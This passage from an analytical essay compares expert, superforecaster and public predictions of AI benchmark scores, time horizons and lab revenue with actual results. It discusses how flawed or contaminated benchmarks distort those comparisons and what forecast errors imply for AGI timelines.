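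It is less certain that the experts underestimated AI's ability. A reader points out in a comment that the 33% score is five problems out of 15. The exact 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is then about 12% to 62%, which includes the 14% forecast. A system with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five of the 15 about 5% of the time, and when many systems take the test, one may do so by luck. The reader also notes that the four best models at the time of the survey had each solved only one problem, but together they had solved three. By that count, GPT-5.2 added only two problems to those AI had already solved.

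In its April–May 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. The best figure at the time was 1.5 hours. For the end of 2026, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. This already exceeded the public's forecast, and nearly eight months remained in which the record could pass the other two.

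Time horizons have no upper limit, so their growth is better measured in doublings than in logits. The experts forecast a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in about eight months, which is 1.2 doublings, or seven months per doubling. With the four-month doubling time that Kokotajlo had adopted in April, the horizon would reach about 6.4 hours by the end of the year. The experts' longer-range forecast was even slower. Their median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, compared with 2028 for superforecasters. The 2030 date would mean nearly three years per doubling after 2026, though the experts' medians may come from different people.

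Forecasts of FrontierMath scores also look far too low. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert expected a score of 75% by 2030 on the benchmark's first three tiers, and the median member of the public expected 50%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the fourth and hardest tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Scores on the easier tiers are therefore very likely above 75% already.

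People disagree about whether one other forecast has come true. ForecastBench compares how well AI systems and superforecasters predict real events. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reports that Nate Silver, the election forecaster, expected AI to match top human forecasters in 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it in one or two. In a later survey of the institute's own panel, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters' score on ForecastBench in 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that the full report differs greatly from the institute's summary.

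In July 2026 the institute announced that AI had reached parity with superforecasters. Dominus (2026) points out in *The copier line* that forecasters receive a market price on some questions, and that none of the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard in August had convincingly beaten that price. An AI system could therefore score about as well as the superforecasters by copying the price. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a different comparison by Metaculus, in which AI was still well behind professional forecasters in May. Whether the 2028 forecast was too pessimistic depends on which comparison is used.

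### What spoils the comparison

A flawed test can make an accurate forecast look wrong. The forecast of 88% on SWE-bench Verified seems optimistic. Epoch AI doubted that bad questions explained the miss, because it put the error rate at 5% to 10%. But OpenAI later audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 84%, which is below the forecast.

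The limit can't be quite that strict, since Epoch AI found that models had collectively solved 87% of the problems. Contamination may be part of the reason. OpenAI's audit also found that some of the problems were in leading models' training data, and a model that has memorized the official solution can pass a test that rejects other correct solutions.

Adding new problems to a benchmark, as LiveCodeBench Pro does, can reduce contamination, but then next year's score comes from a different test. Most of OSWorld's tasks changed in July 2025, midway through the forecast year, and a tenth of them depend on live websites. After publishing its analysis, Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the forecasters' error. In June 2026 it corrected FrontierMath, where 42% of the problems had contained errors, so new scores aren't directly comparable with old ones.

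Benchmark scores also depend on the rules and testing methods. GPT-4 reached 84.3% on MATH in August 2023 with a tool that let it run code, but Steinhardt's contest allowed no calculators. The June record of 69.6% would have been about ten points higher if the best version of that system hadn't trained on forbidden data. For RE-Bench, *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) relies on a mid-year score read off a graph, and both that score and the final one covered only five of the seven tasks. An analyst should therefore specify the test version, the tools and the scorer when recording the forecast.

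The choice of benchmarks can bias forecast errors in one direction. Designers usually pick problems that current systems fail, so scores on a new benchmark start near zero, where a cautious forecast can be far too low but only slightly too high. On a nearly saturated benchmark, the reverse is true. Organizers also prefer benchmarks whose scores they expect to change, and people lose interest in those whose scores stay flat. Choosing benchmarks at random from a list, before seeing any recent scores, would reduce this bias.

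Even with perfect tests, one general advance can raise many scores at once. Across Steinhardt's first round, the tournament, the AI Digest survey and the LiveCodeBench question, 12 of 14 outcomes beat the typical forecast. A sign test that treats all 14 as independent gives p = 0.013. But MATH and MMLU each appear twice, and better language models explain most of the results. Counting each study once leaves four results in the same direction, which gives p = 0.125, and these four aren't fully independent either.

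### From scores to AGI dates

Forecasters who keep underestimating benchmark scores may also be setting their AGI dates too late, because both forecasts depend on how fast AI improves, and an error about one year of progress is likely to grow over twenty. But it is hard to choose how much to correct those dates. Hypermind's forecasters expected AI to take almost four years to get half of MATH right, and it took less than one, so the slippage ratio was about 0.2. Shortening a 20-year AGI forecast in the same proportion would bring AGI within five years, based on a single test.

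The main objection is that benchmarks may be a weak proxy for AGI. A surprisingly high score can mean that AI is improving fast, or that the test was easier to pass without general ability than people had thought. Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance that progress is fast, and thinks a high score is 80% likely if it is fast and 10% likely if it is slow. A high score should then raise her estimate of the chance of fast progress to 67%. But if she also sees a 50% chance that the test measures only a narrow skill, in which case a high score is 80% likely at either speed, the same score should raise her estimate only to 31%.

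Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, whose median for AGI was then around 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who expects AGI to take decades. They differ mainly over how much we can infer about AGI from benchmark progress, so Erdil could predict next year's benchmark scores correctly and still expect AGI much later than Lifland does. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) also reports significant disagreement about how to interpret measurements of AI's research ability, which was one reason for its pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters.

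In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected them later. Those with later dates were slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). A year of benchmark results therefore gave little reason to prefer either group's AGI dates. In the Persuasion Tournament, short-range accuracy was likewise almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-range risks. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also reports that four months of argument hardly changed either side's views on those risks.

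Epoch AI gives reasons to doubt the proxy. RE-Bench was designed to measure automated research, but its tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike real research on millions of lines of code. However, the respondents also underestimated revenue, which is much closer to practical use. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the total was $30.4 billion. AI Digest had given them an outdated starting figure, but even the correct figure, with the threefold growth that the bolder forecasters assumed, would have led to a forecast of only $19.2 billion. If benchmark scores had improved without AI becoming more useful, revenue probably wouldn't have grown nearly fivefold in a year.

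Forecasters have moved their AGI dates in both directions after new results. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved theirs earlier, partly because METR's time horizons had grown faster than they expected. But in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a forecaster at the AI safety group Redwood Research lowered the chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. Benchmark scores rose that year about as much as AI Digest's readers had predicted, though a rise that matches one group's forecast can still be smaller than another forecaster expected.

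A better test would ask forecasters in advance how a high or low score on a particular benchmark would change their AGI date. If a forecaster says that a score of 80% on a research benchmark would move their date five years earlier, but keeps the old date when AI reaches 80%, they have either updated too slowly or changed their mind about the benchmark. Forecasters may also answer that no score would change their date, in which case their benchmark errors can't be used to assess it.
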